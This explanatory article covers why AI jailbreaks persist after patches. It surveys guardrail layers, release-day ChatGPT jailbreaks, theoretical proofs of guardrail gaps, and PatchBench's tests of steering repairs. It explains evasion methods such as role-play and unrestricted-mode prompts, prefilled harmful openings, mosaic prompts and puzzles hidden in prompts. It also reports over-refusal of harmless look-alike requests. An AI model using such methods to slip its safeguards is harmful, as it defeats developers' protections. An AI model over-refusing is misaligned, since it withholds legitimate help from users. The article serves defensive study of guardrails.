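# Why new jailbreaks keep appearing after AI guardrails are patched

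## Guardrails, jailbreaks and the cycle of repair

AI chatbot companies forbid some outputs, such as instructions for building weapons or code for breaking into other people's computers. A *guardrail* is any mechanism meant to stop an AI system from producing forbidden content, whether it sits inside the model or around it. A *jailbreak* is a prompting technique that gets past a model's guardrails. When developers learn of a jailbreak, they usually change the system to block it, but users tend to find another wording that works. People often call this pattern whack-a-mole. It has continued even though the best guardrails have become much harder to get past since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

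Large language models are programs that learn from enormous collections of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict how a text continues. Some of that writing describes crimes and dangerous techniques. Developers filter it, but *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) points out that guardrails suppress what a model has learned without removing it. A jailbreak therefore reaches material that the model could already produce.

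### The layers around a request

A request to a commercial chatbot passes through several guardrails. The first are account rules, which determine what each user may ask for. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

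The next guardrail is a *safety classifier*, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Some classifiers respond to particular words, and others to the apparent purpose of the whole request.

A request that gets through reaches the main model, which has its own guardrail from *refusal training*, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, but nobody can inspect it to get a list of what it will refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

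A classifier may then check the answer, either in full before the user sees it or as the model produces it, in which case the classifier can cut it off partway. Some monitoring happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists this offline monitoring among its guardrails, along with access controls, safety training and classifiers.

Outsiders can only partly see what each of these layers does. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sorted the checks into four groups, by whether they act on the request or the answer and whether they respond to literal wording or intent. They then wrote 13 evasion techniques, each aimed at one group, and ran 3,312 trials on three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Techniques aimed at literal checks on the request scored lowest, at 13% on a measure that gives credit for partial leaks. Those aimed at checks on the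 answer scored 72 to 79%. The researchers saw only the prompts and replies, so their four groups are a hypothesis about how the products work, and checks on the answer may seem weak because of a weakness in refusal training.

A jailbreak has to get past every layer in its path, and a developer can repair whichever layer is quickest to change, which is often a classifier. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes further training of the main model as more durable but expensive, because each model has to be trained separately.

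### One example for the basic terms

Suppose an online bookshop runs a chatbot that will discuss any novel in stock but must not give away how a mystery ends. A customer asks who the murderer is in one mystery, and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks it to write a letter in which the detective tells a niece about the case. This second request is a jailbreak, because the chatbot writes the letter and names the murderer in it.

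Xu and colleagues describe the general form of a jailbreak. The attacker rewords a forbidden request P using some transformation T and sends T(P) to the model M, which returns the answer R = M(T(P)). A judge, human or automatic, then compares R with the original request and ignores the disguised one. The jailbreak succeeds if the judge finds that R fulfils the intent of P. In the bookshop example, it succeeds if the letter tells the customer who the murderer is, even if the letter is badly written.

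A letter that works for this novel and perhaps one or two others is like a *narrow jailbreak*, which unlocks a few forbidden requests. A letter that works for nearly every mystery in the shop is like a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. The boundary between them is a matter of convention. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber attacks. Such a jailbreak can still fail fairly often, and it may not work at all on another company's model.

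The shop's owner hears about the letter and makes a *patch*, a change to the model or a classifier that blocks a known jailbreak. Perhaps the owner adds letter requests to the training examples, each paired with a polite refusal. A week later another customer asks for a page of the detective's diary. This request is a *variant*, a prompt with the same harmful purpose as a known jailbreak but different wording or form. Variants need not be inventive. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for patches, generates 19 variants of every jailbreak by paraphrase, translation and small changes to punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar.

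The patch can also block harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*. For example, the chatbot might now decline to write a letter in which the detective describes a garden, or refuse to say which shelf holds the histories of famous murderers. Canesse and colleagues test for both kinds of mistake, using harmless prompts that copy the structure of the original jailbreak and others that reuse its alarming words.

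To measure how well the patch works, the owner collects 200 attempts to get an ending out of the chatbot, of which 30 succeed. The *attack success rate*, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the forbidden content, is 15%. This rate depends heavily on which attempts are included. It might be zero for 200 copies of the old letter request and 90% for 200 diary requests made on the same day. It also depends on what counts as success, since the chatbot can withhold the name and still rule out all but two suspects. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju got a rate of 22.6% when they counted each answer as either a success or a failure, and 52.7% when they gave weight to partial leaks.

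### The cycle and its first famous run

The bookshop has been through this cycle once. A developer releases a system. Users probe it, out of curiosity or for worse reasons, and somebody publishes a wording that gets past the guardrails. The developer patches the system to block that wording. Then a variant gets through, either because someone has adapted the old wording or because the patch missed one that was already circulating.

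Researchers encountered this problem on a small scale before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander recalled on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a story-writing model to leave out violence but never managed to stop clever prompts from getting around the training.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with two layers of guardrails. It had trained the model with human feedback to reject inappropriate requests, and it used an external filter to warn about or block some unsafe content. OpenAI (2022) expected the filter to miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. It also warned that the model was sensitive to phrasing, so a slight rewording of a question could turn a claim of ignorance into a correct answer. Users could report failures, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits.

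*Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (Mowshowitz, 2022) collects methods that people posted on Twitter and reports that they had found several by the end of the first day. Many framed the forbidden request as something else, such as fiction, a poem or a test of the system. Some attempts failed, and OpenAI already seemed to be adding guardrails. Mowshowitz drew the sweeping conclusion that if a system has a capability, people will find a way to use it, and that no amount of tuning the outputs will remove it.

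In *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), a blogger retried the known methods on December 5, using the same forbidden request about stealing a car each time. A short prompt telling ChatGPT to switch to an unrestricted mode had worked on December 4, but ChatGPT now replied that it could not enter any mode but its default. A longer prompt built on the same idea still worked after the patch, although Mowshowitz had already included it in the release-day collection.

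The evidence is thin in places. A single blogger ran a few trials on a system whose answers vary between attempts (another method worked five times in six) and inferred the patch from the changed reply. The blogger guessed that the longer text either made the model more compliant or confused the filter, but had tested neither idea.

OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023, according to an *MIT Technology Review* passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). Its researchers had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping it would learn to ignore them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes how the company now also runs regression tests, which retry jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on a new model. These tests can show whether known jailbreaks are still blocked, but they don't cover jailbreaks that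 nobody has found yet.

### Software patches and guardrail patches

The word "patch" comes from software, where a flaw usually sits in particular lines of code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the program runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text. This fixes the flaw for every input, including those nobody had thought of, because no wording of the text can become a command.

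A guardrail that learns from examples has no such lines to rewrite. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy centre, observes that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, which often makes their flaws harder to identify precisely than those of ordinary software. Models trained to refuse and safety classifiers both learn a boundary between requests to allow and requests to refuse. The training examples fix that boundary in some places, and the model generalises to fill in the rest. A patch typically moves the boundary by adding examples around the known jailbreak, and the developer has to test to find out how far it moved and in which directions. In the bookshop example, too small a shift leaves the diary open, too large a shift closes off the letter about the garden, and one patch can do both.

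Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws a similar contrast for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into material that a model reads. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the NCSC's view that parameterised queries properly deal with SQL injection, but there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper remedy. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* classes prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

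Developers have some choice about where the boundary lies. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary lands in that band. More blocking also disrupts more harmless use. After a report of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

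Better training can make guardrails both stricter and more accurate, so that they refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version did about as well on synthetic tests, with a 0.38% increase in refusal rates. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to unsafe requests and refuses fewer harmless ones.

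*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) defends the software comparison. Its patch is a short block of learned numbers, equal to 0.003% of the parameters of one Llama-2 model, that goes in front of every prompt. A vendor can send it to customers much like a software update, but the training pulls the model's whole distribution of answers towards that of a safer model rather than removing one identified defect.

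Software patches can also be incomplete, so the difference between them and guardrail fixes is one of degree. Anthropic acknowledges that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but says developers can generally find and patch them more easily than jailbreaks.

### Existence, effort and harm

Describing jailbreak patching as "whack-a-mole" conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether some jailbreak always exists, however often the developer patches; how much time, skill or money the next one takes; and how much harm it permits.

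The evidence so far suggests that most AI systems have universal jailbreaks. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found them in every system they tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Failing to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But in August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentioned one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

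The effort needed to find a jailbreak varies greatly between systems, even though all of them have jailbreaks. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5, and more than $14,000 to find one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. These estimates assume little effort by the attacker, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could probably find far more jailbreaks.

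A jailbreak can also be public, easy to use and nearly harmless. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale that scores what a jailbreak gives an attacker separately from how easily someone can obtain the technique and turn it into an attack. If the jailbreak adds nothing to the tools attackers already have, the scoring stops there. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same behaviour now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

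## Theoretical arguments that a patched guardrail keeps gaps

Most theoretical work on jailbreaks concerns whether every patch must leave some jailbreak working. Some researchers have proposed explanations for the gaps that refusal training leaves and tested them on real models. Others have proved theorems about idealised models and classifiers. These theorems hold for every system that meets their assumptions, but commercial chatbots may not meet them. Proving that a jailbreak exists also doesn't show how hard it is to find.

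### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes. One is a conflict between training goals, which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. In the bookshop, the customer might ask for a letter that opens with "My dear niece, the murderer was". The chatbot complies because it is normally harmless to start with a phrase the user chose. Once it has written the phrase, a name is a far more likely continuation than a refusal.

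The other cause is mismatched generalization. Refusal training uses far fewer and less varied examples than the rest of a model's training, so the model can follow requests in forms that refusal training barely covered, such as unusual encodings or formats.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on both ideas and tried them on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail so that the developer can fix the failure. When they asked GPT-4 to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement, it produced forbidden content for 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when they asked it to begin with just "Hello!". Instructions that banned common refusal phrases worked on 25% of the requests, and the reverse of those instructions worked on none. These comparisons suggest that the conflict mattered, not just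 the extra text.

An encoding attack also supported the coverage explanation. It worked on 34% of the requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the encoded text. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not close guardrail gaps like this one, and that guardrails need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Their results for Claude v1.3 suggest that training a model to resist one family of jailbreaks can leave it open to others. Anthropic had apparently trained this model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. The model even refused a harmless request inside the same role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. However, the researchers counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, regardless of its accuracy.

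They could not inspect the training of these commercial models, so they had only indirect evidence for either cause. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for particular failures were not well enough understood. It refines the hypothesis by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered.

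*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence from compound attacks that supports the coverage explanation. Under this explanation, a model may resist several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them, because its refusal training didn't cover the combination. A developer who blocks ten techniques one by one has therefore not necessarily blocked the 45 possible pairs. Wei and colleagues had also found combinations to be the strongest attacks, with one reaching 94% on GPT-4, but their combinations exploited both causes at once, so the results can't separate the two.

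*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of a prompt as it produces an answer. In four small open models, the weight on the harmful request fell as the surrounding text became a better jailbreak. In Gemma2-9B, the median weight fell from about 80% to about 30% of its level without the jailbreak text. Defences that restored this attention also lowered the attack success rate. These findings are compatible with both of the older causes, and they describe what goes wrong inside the model more than why training permits it.

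### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

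Training can push the first factor almost to zero while leaving the second close to one. The product is then almost zero, so the model looks safe when testers just make the request. But anything that gets the model past its first token leaves only the second factor, which training hardly changed.

The researchers tested this on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has refusal training, began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without that training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with a short apology and refusal. A few words therefore accounted for most of the difference in safety between the two models. Conversely, when the researchers started the trained model's answer with five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did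 so in 57.0%.

Ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own answers, those answers already open with refusals, so the training rarely covers the harmful text that could follow a compliant opening.

Qi and colleagues tried a repair that targets the cause rather than any particular wording. They trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. An attack that adds a computer-optimised string to the request still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's score on ordinary tasks dropped slightly.

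Later work confirmed the weakness and showed that training can reduce it further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that a training method that presents its lessons in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a common method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signals of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signals are easiest to read after the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, so a developer could insert that marker partway through an answer and stop the model there if the signals indicate harm. Shallow refusal therefore looks like a partly correctable fault of particular training methods.

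### Behaviours that training makes rare

The impossibility results begin from more general premises. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, considered a model in which training has made some behaviour very rare without removing it. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The main theorem requires α to be greater than zero, however small. It also assumes that the bad component behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, and that the two components stay distinguishable. This last condition means that, for each new sentence drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must be more than β on average.

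A prompt s then changes the odds between the components according to Bayes' rule:

new odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly e^β, so enough of these sentences will overcome any small starting weight α. The theorem guarantees that some prompt of about (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's limit.

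Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 for two behaviours in Llama models, and β between 5 and 20. Suppose log 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The bad component's initial weight is then about one in 485 million, but the formula gives 2.4, so a prompt of three sentences is enough. A patch that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only log(1,000)/10, or about 0.7 of a sentence, to the prompt length needed. So a very low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use gives little protection against someone who chooses the prompt.

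In the researchers' experiments, prompts of a few sentences turned Llama 2 13B's chat model towards disagreeable and anti-immigration statements. The researchers couldn't extract a badly behaved component from the model itself, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used text from that copy as the prompts. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot would need some substitute for the copy. The theorem also scores behaviour one sentence at a time, and a hostile sentence is much easier to produce than a long set of correct technical instructions.

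The result leaves several defences open. It doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, for example because the model never learned the material. It also doesn't cover separate classifiers or methods that adjust a model's internal workings while it answers. Limits on prompt length could help too, since a smaller α requires a longer prompt. The mixture is also a modelling choice, and real models may not divide into two such components, or their bad component may stop behaving badly in some contexts.

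### Harmless pieces and disguised answers

Other arguments concern classifiers outside the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) started with requests for computer code. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is malicious, so no classifier can sort all programs correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly requires computers with unlimited memory, which don't exist, and they use it mainly to explain why detecting malware is hard in practice.

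They then proved a result for answers of limited length. Suppose a model can follow instructions to encode its answer with any reversible code, the user knows how to decode it, and the classifier sees only the encoded answer. Any innocent-looking text might then encode a forbidden one. If the classifier must treat a forbidden text and its encoded form alike, it has to block every answer or allow every answer. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, though a code interpreter removes much of that difficulty. The strict result also fails for a classifier that reads the request along with the answer, because the request may contain the encoding instructions.

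The argument most relevant to patching is that an attacker doesn't need to disguise a forbidden task. They can divide it into permitted pieces, request each in a separate conversation and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. At the bookshop, a customer could ask in one conversation who was in the house that night, in another who had an alibi, and in a third who stood to inherit. Each answer is harmless, but together they may leave only one suspect. The researchers' own examples involve malicious software whose separate functions all have legitimate uses.

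A forbidden output can be written as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the method of combining them. If a user requests each piece in a separate conversation, a classifier that checks one conversation at a time has no access to S or the other pieces. A patch that blocks one of the pieces also blocks everyone who wants that piece for an ordinary purpose.

How much this helps an attacker depends on who supplies S. A chatbot that will print any letter of the alphabet in a sense permits every piece of every forbidden document, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the document. A mosaic is most dangerous when the attacker understands the overall plan but lacks the skill to make the parts. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think developers must judge the risk case by case, and they recommend treating jailbreaks as a security problem, with access controls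 and user monitoring as well as classifiers. They did not study guardrails that read a model's internal states.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a safety classifier can fail simply because it has less computing power than the model it protects. Their theorem applies to a filter that reads prompts, runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, so it cannot block everything, and those prompts must vary widely.

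The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but can't be solved without a set amount of computation. In the standard example, the solver has to calculate r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two large prime numbers. The person who chose the primes can use them as a shortcut, but anyone else must square a number t times in succession, and extra computers don't help. An attacker can set t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't.

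The attacker then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that generates text uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and an encrypted harmful request, which also look random, so the resulting prompt looks harmless. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter can't tell this prompt from a harmless one without doing more computation than its limit allows.

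This proves that there are models no such filter can protect, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them, because the proof relies on a model that contains a procedure for finding and solving the hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues concede that this model's behaviour is contrived, but argue that attackers have turned contrived weaknesses into real ones before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. The encoding attack on GPT-4 is a simpler case of the same imbalance, because a classifier that can't decode the request can't detect that it's harmful.

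A further theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. It applies only when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, and the researchers note that a filter is trivial to build otherwise. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. Plain instructions for a known weapon would be much easier to judge.

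Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems do not prove this for every real product. The conclusion also does not rule out guardrails that read the model's internal states, such as the signals that *Any-Depth Alignment* describes, or prompt filters about as powerful as the model. A developer using such a filter would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

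### What NIST claims

In *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, released on June 9, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the broader claim that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". On this view, developers can make jailbreaks rare and difficult, but they cannot stop all of them by adding rules, because the enlarged set is still finite. CybersecAsia, a trade news site, summarised the result as an argument that "robustness is mathematically impossible", but that phrase does not appear in NIST's document.

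In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at NIST, adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev represents guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it, and shows that any such checker will fail to accept some true statements. The proof appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

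The statement in the proof has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, but the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and output the prompt that the proof was about. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, and even a million takes only about 20 bits to write. For large n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so when n is large, the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

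The true statement that the checker can't verify is therefore about the length of a program, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The paper concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof lacks a step needed to reach that conclusion. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request follows one finite rule and can't verify those statements about program length either, yet nobody can jailbreak it. To exclude this case, a theorem would have to require the chatbot to answer harmless requests, as Ball and colleagues require of their filters.

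NIST's practical conclusion may still be right, though AISI's universal jailbreaks are better evidence for it than the proof is. Vassilev also points out that the theorem doesn't show attackers how to build a jailbreak, and that a jailbreak for an old set of rules may fail against an updated one. NIST recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, updating regularly and preparing to recover quickly, with the aim of making the next jailbreak require more resources than attackers have. That aim is achievable even if a model nobody can jailbreak is not.

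### How repeated tries add up

A patch can block nearly all variants and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose it blocks 95% of them, and the result of one try does not affect the next. The chance that all k tries fail is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^k. This is about 51% at 14 tries and 90% at 45. The number of tries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of variants that still get through, so if that share falls from 5% to 1%, the attacker needs about five times as many tries for the same chance of success.

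| Variants blocked | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 45 |
| 99% | 69 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,302 |

The 95% is only an illustration, and PatchBench is one attempt to measure the real figure. Qi and colleagues report that repeating a request in the same words can also produce a harmful reply if the sampling settings vary, because a different random choice at the start of the answer may avoid the usual refusal.

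Real variants are not independent, because a patch that detects the idea behind a jailbreak will probably block most rewordings of it. In an extreme case, variants belong to families, and the patch blocks every variant in 95% of families and none in the rest. An attacker who makes 45 tries within one randomly chosen family then has a 5% chance of success, the same as after one try, while an attacker who tries 45 different families still has about a 90% chance. In a milder case, the patch lets through 10% of variants in half the families and none in the other half. The average is still 5%, but 45 tries within one randomly chosen family succeed about 50% of the time, and further tries in that family hardly help.

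This kind of correlation helps the defender only while the attacker stays with one idea. It also means that one success tends to reveal a whole family of working variants, which the attacker can share. Attackers use what they learn from refusals to choose their next try, so the chance of success can rise with each try.

Rate limits slow the attack without changing the chance of success on each try. With five tries a day, the attacker in the original example has a 23% chance of succeeding on the first day and needs nine days to reach 90%, or one day with nine accounts.

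Account bans can also lower an attacker's eventual chance of success. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and b the chance that a failed try leads to a ban. An attacker who continues until success or a ban succeeds with probability p/(p + b(1 − p)). If p is 5%, the attacker's chance is 34% when b is 10%, and under 10% when b is 50%. With b at 10%, using five accounts raises the chance to about 88%. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account and whether the developer recognises failed attempts. Mosaic prompts may never trigger a refusal, which leaves the developer little reason to ban the attacker.

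Rate limits and bans do not protect a model that people can download, because attackers can run it on their own computers as often as they like. They can also write the beginning of its answer themselves.

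## Experiments that repair one failure and test similar prompts

To measure how many variants a patch blocks, researchers have to find a prompt that gets a forbidden answer from a model, repair the model, and then try similar prompts. Some of these prompts should be harmless, because a model that refused everything would block every variant.

Canesse and colleagues designed PatchBench, released in October 2026, for this kind of test. A jailbreak that a model already refuses leaves nothing to repair, so they looked for each model's failures separately. They gave eight open models 15,314 prompts from public collections and used a classifier to pick out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model ranked these answers by harmfulness. The researchers then checked the 200 highest-ranked answers for each model by hand and kept 50 per model. Of these 400 failures,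 38.5% concern weapons, 36% concern cyberattacks, and the rest involve crime, fraud or abuse. The failures came from 309 different prompts, only 68 of which appear in more than one model's set.

For each failure, another language model wrote the 19 harmful variants, ten of which are paraphrases. It also wrote ten harmless look-alikes. Five of these copy the structure of the original prompt, like the bookshop letter about a garden, and five reuse its alarming words, like the question about the histories of famous murderers.

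A repaired model gets two scores, which the researchers average over its 50 failures:

harmful score = refusals of the original prompt and its 19 variants / 20

harmless score = look-alikes answered / 10

A perfect repair would score 100% on both. The harmful score counts only refusals, so a rambling answer that is useless to an attacker still lowers it. A classifier labeled the responses, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 responses.

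### Blocking variants and refusing look-alikes

Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods that alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt and writes an answer. The methods leave the model's trained parameters unchanged. Each relies on a direction r in the activations that separates refusing from complying, and the simplest adds a fixed amount of it:

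h′ = h + αr

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, and α sets the strength of the change. The simplest method, AST, makes this change for every prompt. CAST makes it only when the activations match a pattern learned from harmful prompts. AlphaSteer uses a learned matrix that keeps the change close to zero for typical harmless prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt and adds a second direction that counteracts unnecessary refusals.

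The researchers tested these methods on four of the eight models. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless look-alikes it answered.

| Model | No repair | AST | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
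| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |

The unrepaired models already refused 18 to 40% of the harmful set, even though every original prompt had produced a harmful answer. Small changes to a working jailbreak often break it, so only the increase in refusals should be credited to the repair. For AST on Qwen 3B, that increase is 55.5 points, from 40.1% to 95.6%. Even at 95.6%, the highest refusal rate on the harmful set in the table, an attacker would have an even chance of getting a harmful answer within 16 independent tries.

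AST scored high on refusing harmful prompts, but Qwen 3B answered only 66.8% of the harmless look-alikes after the repair, down from 98.6%. On the same model, AlphaSteer refused 3.1 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts than AST but answered 27.4 points more of the look-alikes. AST was included as a comparison, and the researchers deliberately set its strength to get as many refusals as possible without badly degrading the model's answers. Its results show that a repair can easily look good when it is tested only on harmful prompts.

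In the table, AlphaSteer beat CAST on both scores in all four models, so a better-targeted repair can block more variants while refusing fewer harmless requests. But the best method depends on the model. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters, AlphaSteer refused the most harmful prompts (79.7%) but answered the fewest harmless look-alikes (74.8%), while AST refused only 62.5% and answered 94.5%.

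A general test of ability can miss this damage, so a developer has to measure both general ability and performance on the look-alikes. With CAST, Llama 8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but 26.3 points on the look-alikes. Mistral 7B lost more general knowledge with AdaSteer, 11.9 points, than it lost on the look-alikes, where it dropped only 3.2.

Repairs also differ in which harmless prompts they block. AlphaSteer made Llama 8B refuse many harmless requests that shared a jailbreak's structure but few that shared its words, while CAST made Gemma 4B refuse mainly those that shared its words.

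The look-alikes were designed to be close to the boundary, so a score of 66.8% on harmless prompts doesn't mean that a third of all ordinary requests would fail. Most people rarely send such prompts, but a toxicologist or a security engineer might send them all day. Anthropic's retrained Fable 5 classifier caught harmless coding requests, which suggests that commercial guardrails can cause a similar problem.

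PatchBench is also an easier test for the repairs than its name suggests. The researchers fitted each method once per model, using more than a thousand prompts for some methods, rather than making a separate patch for each failure. They then tested it on prompts built around 50 failures. The test prompts were new, but the fitting data included other failures and variants of the same general types. The harmful scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a repair handles a disguise it had no chance to learn.

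### Retraining on machine-made variants

Developers can also retrain the classifier that screens requests. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could do this after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. In their method, a language model writes imitations of an observed jailbreak that keep its style but make different forbidden requests. The developer then trains the classifier on these imitations and harmless queries.

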